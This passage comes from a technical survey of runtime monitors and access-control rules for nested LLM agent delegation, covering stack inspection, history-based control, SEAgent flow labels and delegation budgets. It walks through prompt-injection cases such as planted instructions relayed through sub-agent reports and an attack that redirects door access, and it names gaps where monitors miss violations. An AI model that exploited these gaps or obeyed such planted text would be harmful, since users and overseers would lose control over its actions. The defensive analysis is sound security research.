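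CaRet also has limits. In an example from Alur and colleagues, every lock operation in a procedure must be followed by an unlock before the procedure returns. CaRet can express this rule if the same procedure performs both operations. It seems unable to express the version in which a procedure nested inside it may perform either one, although Alur and colleagues say that proving this appears difficult. The equivalent rule for agents would be that whenever anyone turns on bypass mode during T's work, someone turns it off before T returns. The mode property above doesn't need such a rule, because it compares the mode at the start and end of each call and ignores the individual switches. For rules that do need it, Alur and colleagues define a richer logic, Nested Word Temporal Logic, which can express everything about nested words that first-order logic can.

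### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor usually has to judge a run that is still going on. A property may hold so far and fail later, or a requirement may be open and still be met. Decker and colleagues use four verdicts:

- *True*: the property holds, however the run continues.
- *Presumably true*: nothing has violated the property yet, but a later event could.
- *Presumably false*: some requirement is still open, but a later event could meet it.
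- *False*: the property has failed, and no later event can repair it.

The table applies them to the running example. The last row uses the variation in which D leaves the session in bypass mode.

| Property | After event 4 | After event 5 | After event 7 | After O returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent writes to the repository | presumably false | presumably false | true | true |
| Every instance that starts also returns | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true |
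| Every return restores the mode (D leaves bypass on) | presumably true | false | false | false |

A rule about every event can become false during a run but never true, because the next event might break it. A harness can therefore block or raise an alarm as soon as the verdict is *false*. *Presumably false* is normal while sub-agents are working and matters mainly when the log ends. In the second row, that verdict at the end of the log would mean that some instance crashed, hung or continued unrecorded.

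The monitor stores obligations on a stack. When T starts D in ask mode, the monitor pushes the obligation "the mode is *ask*". When D returns, the monitor pops the obligation and compares it with the mode on the return event. Each event needs one transition and at most one push or pop.

Decker and colleagues call a monitor impartial if it returns *true* or *false* only when every continuation of the run would give the same verdict, and anticipatory if it does so as early as possible. Their four-valued monitor is impartial but can be late. For example, no run can satisfy the contradictory requirement that some agent eventually deploys and that no agent ever deploys, yet the four-valued monitor would report *presumably false* until a deployment happened. For such cases they construct an anticipatory monitor with the three verdicts *true*, *false* and *inconclusive*. It covers all of CaRet,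 including the step to the caller, which the four-valued monitor does not support.

A rule that an agent may pass on the fetch permission only if its caller granted it that permission therefore needs the three-valued monitor. In the worst case, the time needed to build that monitor can grow as a triple exponential in the length of the formula, compared with a double exponential for the four-valued monitor. Developers build the monitor only once, before it runs, but these bounds are still a reason to keep formulas short and to avoid listing hundreds of instances or permissions in a single property.

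Rosu, Chen and Ball built monitors for a version of CaRet in 2008. According to Decker and colleagues, their method checks rules of the form "at every event, some condition on the past holds". It rewrites the formula after each event and keeps a separate stack. Many permission rules have this form, because whether an agent may act now usually depends on earlier grants. Such a rule can be checked at each event without knowing what happens later. However, the method cannot express requirements such as the eventual return of a sub-agent.

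### Precedents in intrusion detection and microservices

Security researchers used call stacks to detect attacks on ordinary programs well before language-model agents existed. In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), Wagner and Dean used a program's source code to model the requests it could make to the operating system, and one version of the model included a stack. In *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* (2003), Feng and colleagues read the return addresses on the stack at each request and learned from normal runs which paths to expect. In both cases, a departure from the model suggested that an attacker had taken control of the program.

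The idea of judging an action together with its stack transfers to agents better than the models of program behaviour do. A program's code limits the order of its requests, but a language model chooses each action as it goes, so the permitted sequences can't be derived from source code. A model of an agent's normal behaviour would also have to cover legitimate tasks that differ widely. Hand-written rules, such as the two above, avoid the problem.

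The closest working precedent for such rules comes from microservices, the small programs that together make up a large web application. One user request can lead a service to call others, which call more in turn, forming a tree much like a delegation tree. *SafeTree* (Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu, 2025) lets developers write rules about this tree and compiles them into visibly pushdown automata. In the paper's hospital example, the service that handles medical tests must call a service that removes patients' identities before it calls the outside laboratory. Checking each pair of services separately cannot enforce this order, because each call is acceptable by itself.

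A proxy next to each service, rather than a central monitor, intercepts the service's requests and responses and runs the automaton's transitions for them. Each request carries the automaton's current state in a header, a short field attached to the message, while the stack entries remain at the proxies. A proxy cannot determine which incoming request caused which outgoing one, so Grewal and colleagues require each service to copy the header from each incoming request to the outgoing requests it causes.

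They tested twelve policies on a hospital application and a hotel booking application. The automata had between 6 and 38 states, so the header needed at most six bits. Checking a policy added between 0.216 and 1.117 milliseconds to a request on average. Running four copies of one policy at once added 0.676 milliseconds, compared with 0.278 for a single copy. In synthetic applications with call trees two to five levels deep, checking added an average of 0.082 milliseconds per call.

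The tests ran on one machine under light load, so they say little about a busy data centre. For agents, the delay would hardly matter, because a single step of a large model commonly takes seconds. Other restrictions matter more:

- The prototype reports a violation only after the whole tree has finished. That would be too late for event 4, when D uses the deploy credential. Grewal and colleagues expect that some policies would allow earlier blocking.
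- Policies cannot refer to the arguments of a call. They could forbid T to start D, but not limit D to certain addresses.
- The automata read only calls and returns. D's use of the credential would have to appear as a call to a deployment service.
- Each service must wait for the ones it calls. If calls overlap, their returns may arrive out of order.

In an agent system, the harness would act as the proxy. It starts each sub-agent, so it can attach the state itself instead of relying on the model to copy it.

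### Monitors for language-model agents

A single query of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no published monitor for language-model agents that uses nested words, though one may exist that is described in other terms. The recent monitors described here all work on flat sequences.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies from a search in May 2026, takes the same approach. It defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, in which handing a sub-task to another agent counts as one action. The survey rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but finds that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

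*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a flat monitor that records each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and a position in the sequence. Developers write rules such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the sequence and checks the rules it can already decide. When it blocked a violating call with a warning but let the model override the block, compliance rose for five of seven models, while two strong models did slightly worse.

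*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps a list of tool calls, their outputs and relevant facts from the tools' databases. Agent-C translates rules written by developers into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check each call against them while the model is still writing it. One rule lets an agent open an order only after it has looked up the user and confirmed that the order is theirs. In tests with retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5, and both models also completed more tasks. These figures cover only the rules that developers wrote, and none of those described concerns delegation.

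Other projects make similar choices. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a temporal logic with time limits and data values to sequences of tool calls. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a sequence and checks rules about its past. It also mentions logics that refer to an event's causes, for use with distributed agent workflows. These may model delegation more closely because they follow causal links as well as the order of the log.

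Flat monitors can handle part of the problem if each agent instance has its own. Each monitor then reads a sequence close to the abstract path of its instance, with each sub-agent reduced to a request and a report. It can check rules such as "T runs the tests before it returns", but not rules that connect levels, such as "D must leave T's permission mode as it was".

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a general condition for when a log contains enough information. Let *obs*(τ) be the part of a run τ that reaches the monitor, and let *b*(τ) be the correct verdict. An exact monitor is possible only if

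*obs*(τ) = *obs*(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

for all runs τ and τ′ that can occur. Apply this to a log that lists only "deploy, write". It looks the same whether T or D used the deploy credential. If a rule allowed T to deploy but not D, no monitor could judge both runs correctly from that log, however sophisticated its logic.

Ferrando tested the effect of a missing identifier with a small scripted workflow in which an agent may report on an incident only after someone has approved a report on that incident. Six of the eight report requests were unsafe and two were safe. When events carried the identifier of their incident, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. Without the identifier, one unsafe request got through because the monitor accepted an approval meant for a different incident. When the monitor received only events from the tool connection, which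 did not include the approvals, it blocked both safe requests. The test shows how the failure arises but not how often it would occur in practice, since no language model took part.

Ferrando's identifiers separate tasks, and in the experiment nested calls inherited the identifier of the task that started them. If O, T and D all inherited one identifier, a monitor could tell their work from another user's task but could not tell D's actions from T's. Each instance therefore needs its own name and a pointer to its parent.

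Once a log has both, there are alternatives to a nested word. AgentLTL rules can refer to every value of a certain kind in the log, so a developer could add instance names to its records and write "for every instance, the mode at its return equals the mode at its start". Elkoussy and Perez also mention PCAS, which represents the state of several agents as data and queries it in Datalog, a language with recursive rules. A recursive query could follow parent pointers to any depth.

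The stack's main advantage is that it needs less memory. The monitor keeps a frame only while its instance is open, whereas a query over the whole log has to retain or index much more. The stack's weakness is that it depends on the order of events. If the harness drops one return event, that instance's frame stays on the stack, and the return of every caller still open beneath it pairs with the wrong call. Storing the instance's name in each frame lets the monitor detect this error, which would otherwise go unnoticed, and then rebuild the stack from the parent pointers.

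## Using the chain of callers to judge a privileged action

At event 3 of the running example, T gives D the fetch permission, which T does not hold. A monitor that looked only at D's frame would let D download files, because D's grant includes fetch. Stack inspection avoids this mistake by examining the grant of every agent instance still on the stack.

### Stack inspection in Java

In the late 1990s, web browsers ran small Java programs from untrusted sites alongside trusted libraries that could read and delete files. An untrusted program had no such rights, but it could call a library that did. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the solution that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted. Before a dangerous operation, the Java runtime searches the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. If it reaches code that lacks the permission, it refuses the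 operation. If it reaches code that holds the permission and has explicitly asserted it, it stops searching and allows the operation. Asserting a permission makes the code responsible for its use, whoever the callers are.

With agent instances in place of procedures, the check for a permission *p* is:

```
check(p):
    for each frame on the stack, newest first:
        if p is not in the frame's grant: refuse
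        if the frame has asserted p: allow
    allow
```

The same rule can be written as an intersection of permission sets. Number the frames from 1 (O, the oldest) to *n* (the newest), and let *G*ᵢ be the grant in frame *i*. If no instance has asserted *p*, the monitor allows the action exactly when

*p* ∈ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

If any instance has asserted *p*, let *k* be the newest one that has. The monitor then only has to check that *p* is in every set from *G*ₖ to *G*ₙ.

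The rule requires every instance on the caller path to hold *p*, from the action back to either the user's request or the nearest instance that holds and has asserted *p*. Alur and colleagues list stack inspection among the properties that need a logic of nesting, such as CaRet.

The table applies the rule to the running example. It assumes that the monitor only raises alarms, so the run continues after a refusal.

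| Action | Frames on the stack | Intersection of grants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| D downloads a file | O, T, D | {read} | Refuse: T lacks fetch |
| D uses the deploy credential | O, T, D | {read} | Refuse: no frame holds deploy |
| O writes to the repository | O | {read, write, test, fetch} | Allow |

The rule applies to actions, so it flags only the download that follows event 3, not event 3 itself. Checking the grant when it is issued would catch the problem one step earlier.

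According to Wallach and Felten, when the search reached the end of the stack without finding an assertion or a missing permission, Netscape refused the operation, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it. The pseudocode above follows Sun and Microsoft. Their rule suits agents because the oldest frame already holds a grant from the user. Under Netscape's rule, O could not write to the repository until some component had asserted the write permission.

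Java also let programs reach the operating system only through the runtime's entry points, which contained the checks. Most agent software lacks this restriction. If an agent's shell bypasses the harness, the monitor never runs the check, even though it has the correct call stack.

### Asserting a privilege

Without assertions, an agent could never offer a service that its callers are not allowed to perform. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, describe a trusted display function that keeps a log file. When a program without file permissions calls the function, the basic rule blocks the log entry. The function can avoid this by asserting the file permission for that one write.

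An agent system could use the same pattern for deployment. Suppose O may call a release service that holds the deploy permission. The service checks that the tests passed and that the user approved this version, then asserts deploy and publishes the software. O never receives the permission and can cause a deployment only if those checks pass.

In Java, a privilege assertion is a line of code that someone can review before the program runs. If a language model could assert a privilege by emitting a tool call, an attacker could plant text that causes it to do so. Ordinary code, such as the release service, should therefore make the assertion, and only after checking the request.

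The check has to cover the arguments as well as the caller. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann's *Beyond Stack Inspection* describes a trusted Java component that asserts the right to write its log file but lets any other component set the file's name. An untrusted component can change the name to that of a password file and then call the trusted one, which overwrites the passwords. Stack inspection allows this because it stops at the assertion and never checks the untrusted caller. Hardy's compiler made the same mistake, but here the programmer used an assertion to turn off the check that would have caught it.

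### Storing and passing on the caller chain

The monitor can compute the intersection once, when an instance starts, and store it in the new frame instead of searching the whole stack at every action. Each later check then reads only the newest frame. T's frame holds {read, test}, and D's holds {read}. Fournet and Gordon show that computing the intersection in advance gives the same results as searching the stack on demand. When an instance asserts permissions, the monitor adds to the stored set those that are also in the instance's own grant, and removes them when the assertion ends.

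Wallach and Felten implement the idea by passing the current security state to each procedure as an extra argument. With a finite number of code owners and permissions, only finitely many states are possible, so a pushdown automaton can track them.

The method also covers calls between machines. The calling machine sends its security state with the request, and the receiving machine treats that state as a claim by the caller. A machine gains little by sending a false state, because the most powerful request it can make is for access under its own authority, and this works only if the receiver already trusts it with that access.

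When agents run on different servers, the harness, not the model, should send the caller chain, and the receiving side should accept it only from harnesses it trusts.

### Influence that remains after a return

The verdict on O's write at event 7 is much weaker than the other two. T and D have left the stack, so their grants no longer count, but their reports are still in O's context.

Java has the same problem in a milder form. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a case where A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C. The call to C may depend on B's result, but B is no longer on the stack. In one of Fournet and Gordon's examples, a trusted function asks an untrusted one for a file name and then displays that file. The untrusted function returns the name of a secret file, and every later check succeeds because only trusted code is still on the stack.

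Pistoia and colleagues found the same pattern in Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. A component without permission to read a system setting could influence which setting a trusted component read. Java's designers could reasonably expect programmers to check returned values in the few places where they mattered. Abadi and Fournet doubt that relying on programmers in this way works even for ordinary programs, because many library functions were written without considering untrusted callers or results.

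The problem is larger for language models because a report in a model's context can affect any later action, whereas a Java program uses a returned file name only where its code refers to that variable. Suppose D reads a library's documentation, which contains a planted instruction to add a download command to the build script. D includes the instruction in its report as a recommended fix, T passes it on, and O adds the command to the script. At that moment the stack contains only O, which holds the write permission. O has seen the instruction only in T's report, which may not show that the text came from outside.

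Fixing the sequence of actions in advance does not fully solve this. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The planned calls were correct, but an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so carrying out the plan gave the attacker access.

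### Counting everything that has run

Abadi and Fournet propose history-based access control, which also takes account of code that has returned. The runtime keeps a single set of current rights, *C*. Whenever a piece of code with static rights *G* runs, the runtime updates the set:

*C* ← *C* ∩ *G*

Returning from a call does not restore the rights the caller had before the call, whereas in stack inspection it does. The table shows the difference for the running example.

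| After event | Rights under stack inspection | Rights under history-based control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User starts O | {read, write, test, fetch} | {read, write, test, fetch} |
| 2. O starts T | {read, test} | {read, test} |
| 3. T starts D | {read} | {read} |
| 5. D returns to T | {read, test} | {read} |
| 6. T returns to O | {read, write, test, fetch} | {read} |

At event 7, the monitor refuses O's write. This prevents O from acting in the repository on any instructions planted in D's report, but if the report was accurate, it blocks the repair that the user asked for. After D returns, T can no longer run the test suite either, which is T's whole purpose.

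With the same static rights and no explicit changes to them, history-based rights are always a subset of stack-based rights. A developer who switches to history-based control may therefore see more refusals but does not lose any protection. According to Banerjee and Naumann, stack inspection protects trusted code from untrusted callers, while history-based control can also protect callers from the code they call.

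The main drawback is that the rule blocks actions that the earlier code did not influence. In an example from Pistoia and colleagues, a program calls an untrusted component that only prints a start-up message, then writes to a file whose name the program chose itself. History-based control blocks the write, but would allow it if the programmer swapped the two steps, even though neither step depends on the other. In the running example, O could write to the repository before starting T but not afterwards. An orchestrator that uses many narrow sub-agents would soon have almost no rights left, so the rule penalises developers for limiting the rights they give sub-agents.

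Abadi and Fournet include an operation called Accept for restoring rights. The program saves its current rights, runs the untrusted code, checks the result and then restores selected rights from those it saved. If O's harness ran T inside an Accept for the write permission, O would have {read, write} after event 6.

Accept depends on how well the returned result can be checked, so it is most useful when sub-agents return short, structured results. If T must return a library name and a version number, the harness can compare both with a list of published releases. But ordinary code cannot establish that a page of advice is harmless. A second model could review the advice, but planted text might influence that model as well.

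History-based control also has a gap that matters more for agents than for Java programs. It considers only the grants of code that has run, and a web page has no grant of its own. If O downloads a page directly instead of using D, only O's grant counts, so O keeps all its permissions even though the page's text has entered its context. To close this gap, the monitor has to assign rights to documents as well as to agents.

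### Labelling returned data

Pistoia and colleagues propose a compromise between the two rules. Their system labels each value with the set of permissions shared by all the code that influenced it. If a program combines a value labelled *R*₁ with one labelled *R*₂, the result is labelled *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂. Before a protected operation, the system inspects the stack as usual and also checks the labels of the values the operation uses.

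This gives the right result in both file examples. When an untrusted component supplies the file name, the name's label lacks the write permission, so the system refuses the write. When the untrusted component only prints a message, the file name keeps the trusted program's label and the system allows the write. The paper also proves that untrusted inputs have not affected any value that passes the check.

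The proof relies on knowing the program's code. An untrusted input can influence a variable's value by causing the program to skip an assignment to it. The system therefore also updates the labels of variables that the other branch of a condition would have changed, a step that can't be applied to a language model because it has no such branches to examine.

A model also combines everything in its context when it chooses an action. If O's context contains the user's request, labelled with all four of O's permissions, and T's report, labelled {read}, the strict rule labels O's next action {read}, which is the same result as under history-based control. Labels allow more than history-based control only if the harness restricts only certain flows or keeps some text away from the model that chooses the action.

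SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, restricts certain flows through mandatory access control, in which an administrator's rules apply regardless of what the agents or their users prefer. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Agents also have a trust label, and document databases have labels for trust and privacy.

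While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information travels. A tool's result adds an edge from the tool to the agent, and a message adds an edge from sender to recipient. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. One policy denies any path from an external tool with unverified results to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes, however many agents lie between them. A policy can have SEAgent ask the user instead of refusing the call. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

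In the running example, a download by D would create the path

download tool → D → T → O → write tool

If the developer labelled writing to the repository as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would deny event 7. Unlike history-based control, it would allow the write if D had only read files in the repository. Policies can test a tool's arguments, so the developer could also add a narrower policy that lets O edit the file listing library versions. An attacker could then still influence which version O chose, but could not get O to change the build script.

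SEAgent would not necessarily catch event 4. If D used the deploy credential before downloading anything, there would be no path from an untrusted source, and SEAgent would allow the call by default. SEAgent restricts which actions information can lead to but does not check whether D was ever granted the deploy permission, so it has to be used alongside a separate check of permission grants.

#### Results for SEAgent

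Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.14 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 0.82 percent against an agent protected by IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, and none against one protected by SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, between 7 and 80 percent of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and none against the agent protected by SEAgent.

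These zeros depend on the labels. A model proposed labels for the benchmark tools and people corrected them, and the policies deny the flows that these attacks need. The tests show that the policies work when the labels are right, but they provide less evidence about a system whose developers have mislabelled a tool.

Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank, a collection of ordinary tasks that they rewrote as single requests. SEAgent raised none on tasks with one or two tools. On tasks with three or more, the false alarm rate was 5.13 percent, from two cases. In both, the agent read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also allow an attack through an edited article, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

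The evidence on delegation is more limited. For confused deputy attacks, Ji and colleagues present a case study rather than a benchmark. A web search agent from an unverified source tells a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent denies the call because the path starts at an untrusted agent. In a larger test with five to nine agents, they measured speed and task success but switched off the labels and policies because the tools were simulated. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents.

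SEAgent also clears both the graph and the agents' contexts at the end of each round, which runs from a user's request until the agents stop. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round could trigger a false alarm in the next. It clears the contexts too because otherwise a planted instruction to act "on next request" would survive there with no record of its origin. A separate memory component restores earlier text when a new request depends on it, along with the matching part of the graph.

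This memory can reduce correctness. In a test on the original API-Bank dialogues, average correctness fell from 72.97 percent without SEAgent to 68.29 percent with it. On tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.39 to 50 percent. Clearing the memory at the end of each round would do little for a coding agent that works on one request for hours, because its whole session may be a single round.

### Influence and the comparison of runs

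SEAgent's graph shows that D's report reached O before O wrote to the repository, but it cannot show whether the report affected the write. Suppose the report recommends version 2.4 of a library and O then writes "2.4" into the configuration. The sequence of events is the same whether O followed the report or would have written "2.4" anyway because the user asked for it.

Whether D's report influenced O's write depends on what O would have done with a different report. If O would write "2.4" whatever D returned, the report had no influence. Determining influence therefore requires comparing several possible runs, but a monitor sees only one. Siu and colleagues reach a related conclusion about the model itself. Their framework assumes a function that identifies which inputs contained the instructions behind an action, but they treat this function as an ideal because real defences have to infer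 those inputs from the workings of a neural network.

Security researchers call a property that compares runs a hyperproperty. Winter and Zimmermann (2026), in *Logics for Context-Free Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic for hyperproperties of nested behaviour. It adds statements about "every run" and "some run" to visibly pushdown automata. A typical formula has the form

∀π. ∃π′. *A*

and means that for every run π there is a run π′ such that the automaton *A* accepts the two together. For agents, a formula of this kind could require that for every run of O with D's report, some run with an empty report contains the same privileged actions by O. The automaton's stack would let it compare O's own actions while skipping what happened inside T and D.

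Winter and Zimmermann show that a program can automatically check such a formula when the formula switches once between "every" and "some" and the automaton's stack follows only the runs introduced first. In the example, the stack would follow the nesting of π. If it had to follow π′ instead, no algorithm could decide every case. This restriction matters for agents because a different report might lead O to start different sub-agents, and the automaton could not use its stack to follow their nesting.

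The method applies to finite models of a system, and the paper does not test agents or monitor live runs. A developer might use the method to check the permission rules of a small harness before release. A language model is far too large to write out as a finite model, and earlier work cited by Winter and Zimmermann shows that checking becomes undecidable, even for simpler formulas, when the system has an unbounded stack.

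Developers can approximate the comparison by running O again with D's report removed. Because models sample their output, O may act differently even with an identical context, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Many reruns would give an estimate of the report's influence. This could help an investigation, but it would usually take too long for deciding whether to allow an action. A live monitor can instead assume that anything an agent has read may have influenced it. SEAgent makes this assumption, so it needs only one run but also blocks some harmless actions.

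### What each rule catches and blocks

| Rule | Catches | Misses | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack inspection | D's download and D's use of the deploy credential | O's write on instructions from D's report | Services that callers lack permission to perform, unless trusted code asserts the permission |
| History-based control | Both of D's actions, and O's write after the reports return | Planted text in a page that O downloads itself | O's repair, and T's tests after D returns |
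| SEAgent's labelled flows | O's write after D has downloaded unverified text | D's use of the credential if no untrusted text came first; flows through mislabelled tools | Sensitive actions that legitimately use outside information |

Stack inspection is the easiest check to justify applying to every privileged call. It needs only the grants the monitor already holds, and it refuses an action only when some instance responsible for it lacks the permission. Flow policies are a useful second check for actions that could do serious damage, such as changing a build script or publishing software, because an occasional unnecessary question to the user is acceptable there. History-based control is too strict for an orchestrator that has to act on its sub-agents' reports. It fits an agent such as D better, because D reads untrusted material, returns a short result and has no privileged work afterwards.

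## Recursive, parallel and long-running sub-agents

The stack-based checks described so far depend on every sub-agent eventually returning and on its parent waiting for it, but agent software doesn't guarantee either. An agent can delegate without end, start several sub-agents at once, or finish while a sub-agent is still working.

### Endless delegation

An agent that can start sub-agents can delegate its whole task to one. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), which presents a memory design called Lossless Context Management, describes how this can continue forever. Each agent starts a sub-agent with an identical prompt, and none of them ever does the work.

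No permission rule forbids an agent from starting copies of itself. Attenuation lets a parent pass on its grant unchanged, so in the running example O could start a second orchestrator with {read, write, test, fetch}, and stack inspection would allow this no matter how many copies already existed. A monitor therefore needs a separate rule about the size or shape of the delegation tree.

### Depth caps and shared budgets

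The simplest rule is a cap on depth. The harness gives the first agent depth 0 and each child a depth one greater than its parent's, and it refuses to start any agent whose depth would exceed the cap. With a cap of three, a chain that would otherwise be endless stops after four agents.

A depth cap does not limit the number of agents by much. If every agent starts *b* children down to depth *d*, the number of instances is

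*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1)

Five children per agent and a depth of three give 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 instances.

| Children per agent | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 156 | 781 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

The monitor never holds more than four frames if the 156 agents run one at a time, but it may have to hold all 156 if they run in parallel. A harness that caps depth should also cap the total number of children each agent can start. Limiting only how many run at once isn't enough, because an agent can start new ones as earlier ones finish.

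A budget shared by the whole tree avoids this calculation. The harness keeps one counter for the user's request and reduces it by one each time an agent starts, so a budget of 20 allows at most 20 instances, however they are nested. It has to check and reduce the counter in one atomic step, or two agents running in parallel could both use the last unit. When agents run on different servers, each parent can instead divide its remaining budget among its children. This needs no central counter, but one branch may run out while another has units left.

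The budget can also count tokens. A token budget stops an agent that loops without delegating, which a count of instances would miss. It does not stop a shell command that is already running, because the command uses no tokens. Working mainly from documentation, Li and colleagues list sub-agent depth and tokens among the resources that coding agents leave unlimited. Products may differ on depth, since Codex CLI's harness already tracks it.

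Both limits act late. With a budget of 20, an endless chain creates 20 agents that do no work before it stops. The harness can catch the simplest cases earlier by refusing any new task that exactly matches the task of an agent above it, although a reworded copy would get through.

### Requiring each delegation to reduce the task

Ehrlich and Blackman require a sub-agent that wants to start another to declare the work it is handing over and the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call with an instruction to do the task directly. They argue that each level must then have strictly less responsibility than the one above, so the delegation has to end even though there is no depth cap.

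The rule has three exemptions. It does not apply to the first agent, which has no parent, or to read-only exploration agents, which cannot start others. It also does not apply when an agent splits its work into independent parallel tasks, on the grounds that siblings do not form a nested chain.

The rule does not support the claim that delegation must end. A sub-agent could hand over "repair the build" and keep "check the result", its child could make the same declaration, and so could every agent after it. Each would have named some work of its own, but the delegated task would never get smaller. Proving that the chain ends requires a quantity that falls with each delegation and cannot fall forever, such as the number of files. If every child had to receive fewer files than its parent, the chain would end, but a prose description of a task provides no such number.

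The exemption for parallel work leaves another gap. An agent could split its task into a trivial part and a part containing nearly everything, and the agent that received the larger part could do the same. Ehrlich and Blackman's own tool for parallel work lets sub-agents call it again. They report no endless recursion in their use of it, probably because each level worked on a smaller unit. They also report no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but the benchmark they used tests reasoning over long texts and was not designed to provoke it. The rule is reasonable for catching pointless delegation early, but it should supplement a numeric limit.

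### Depth limits inside the agent call

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, make the limit part of the programming language. In their system, the model answers each request by writing a program in Haskell, and a type checker decides whether the program may run. The program can itself call agents. In the formal model, every agent call carries a depth bound *n* and an expected result type *t*:

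1. A call with bound *n* + 1 asks the model for a program whose own agent calls have bounds of at most *n*.
2. The type checker compares the program with *t*.
3. If the program passes, it runs. If not, the call returns a value that signals failure.
4. A call with bound 0 always returns the failure value.

The bound falls with every level, so nesting must eventually stop. A program can still make infinitely many calls, because it can contain an endless loop that calls an agent with bound 2 on each iteration. Zhou and colleagues therefore mention termination and bounded resources as possible extensions.

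Depth also means something different here, because the program looks at a search result by calling a new agent and putting the result in that agent's prompt, and only then decides what to do next. Ten results read in a row use ten levels of depth, where most products would record one agent taking ten steps. A depth cap that suits those products could therefore be far too tight for this design.

The system prompt tells the model to make some progress before delegating and not to forward the whole problem. This is only an instruction, and a program that violates it could still pass the type checker.

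The type restricts nested agents by letting a program call only sub-agents with the same permitted effects as its own or fewer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues forced sub-agents to carry out any planted instructions they read. With policies on, the system resisted all 735 attacks for each of four models, compared with between 425 and 621 without policies. The policies also blocked useful work, reducing the number of tasks completed with Claude Opus 4.7 from 523 to 351.

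| Remedy | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Depth cap | Levels of nesting | Very wide trees |
| Shared budget | Instances or tokens in the whole tree | An endless chain until the budget runs out |
| Scope reduction | Delegation by an agent that keeps no work | Delegation that keeps only a token amount of work |
| Depth-bounded calls | Levels of nesting, with policies that cannot loosen | Any number of calls at each level |

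A shared budget is the only one of the four that limits the total size of the tree by itself.

### What finite delegation can compute

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves a direct link between hierarchical delegation and the stack. The paper models an agent's work as a graph of quests. Each quest has a fixed goal and a response that the agent fills in, and the agent sees only its current quest and a limited number of neighbouring ones. In a *finite quest decision process*, the agent can gather input or start a sub-quest. After finishing a quest, it returns to the parent and cannot change earlier responses.

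The main theorem is that such a process is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton. Open quests correspond to stack entries, and the agent always returns to the latest one. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's context is finite, and so are the sets of possible goals and responses.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input.
- Each quest has a limited number of children.
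- The agent works on one quest at a time.

The result depends on these assumptions. If the agent can create several sub-quests before choosing among them, the process is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton. If a quest can have unlimited children, the process becomes as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of general computation. The same is true if the agent can retrieve its earlier results from an unlimited history, provided its queries can depend on more than its current finite context.

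Retrieval also saves work. Viriyasuthee's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If the first two numbers are given, an agent that starts a new sub-quest for every term needs 13,529 quests to compute the twentieth. With stored results, it computes only 20 values. Coding agents that cannot share results repeat work in the same way when several branches each start a dependency checker for the same library.

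Actual coding agents probably fall outside the theorem, because they can write notes to files and read them later, which gives them storage beyond the stack. A monitor can still follow their delegation with a stack, because it only has to track when agents start and return, however complicated the computation in between. This still requires the last assumption, that agents work one at a time.

### Why parallel sub-agents break a single stack

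Suppose T starts two dependency checkers at once, D₁ with {read, fetch} and D₂ with {read}, and D₁ finishes first. The log reads:

⟨T  ⟨D₁  ⟨D₂  D₁⟩  D₂⟩  T⟩

The monitor pushes a frame for D₁ and then one for D₂. When D₁ returns, D₂'s frame is on top, so the monitor reports an error even though nothing went wrong.

Turning off that alarm would not be enough, because the stack also records the wrong callers. While both checkers are running, D₂'s frame sits above D₁'s as though D₁ had started D₂. A check on D₁'s action then includes D₂'s grant and can wrongly refuse the action. The check could also wrongly allow D₁ to deploy under D₂'s authority if D₂ were trusted code that had asserted the deploy permission, because a search from the top of the stack would stop at that assertion before reaching D₁'s frame.

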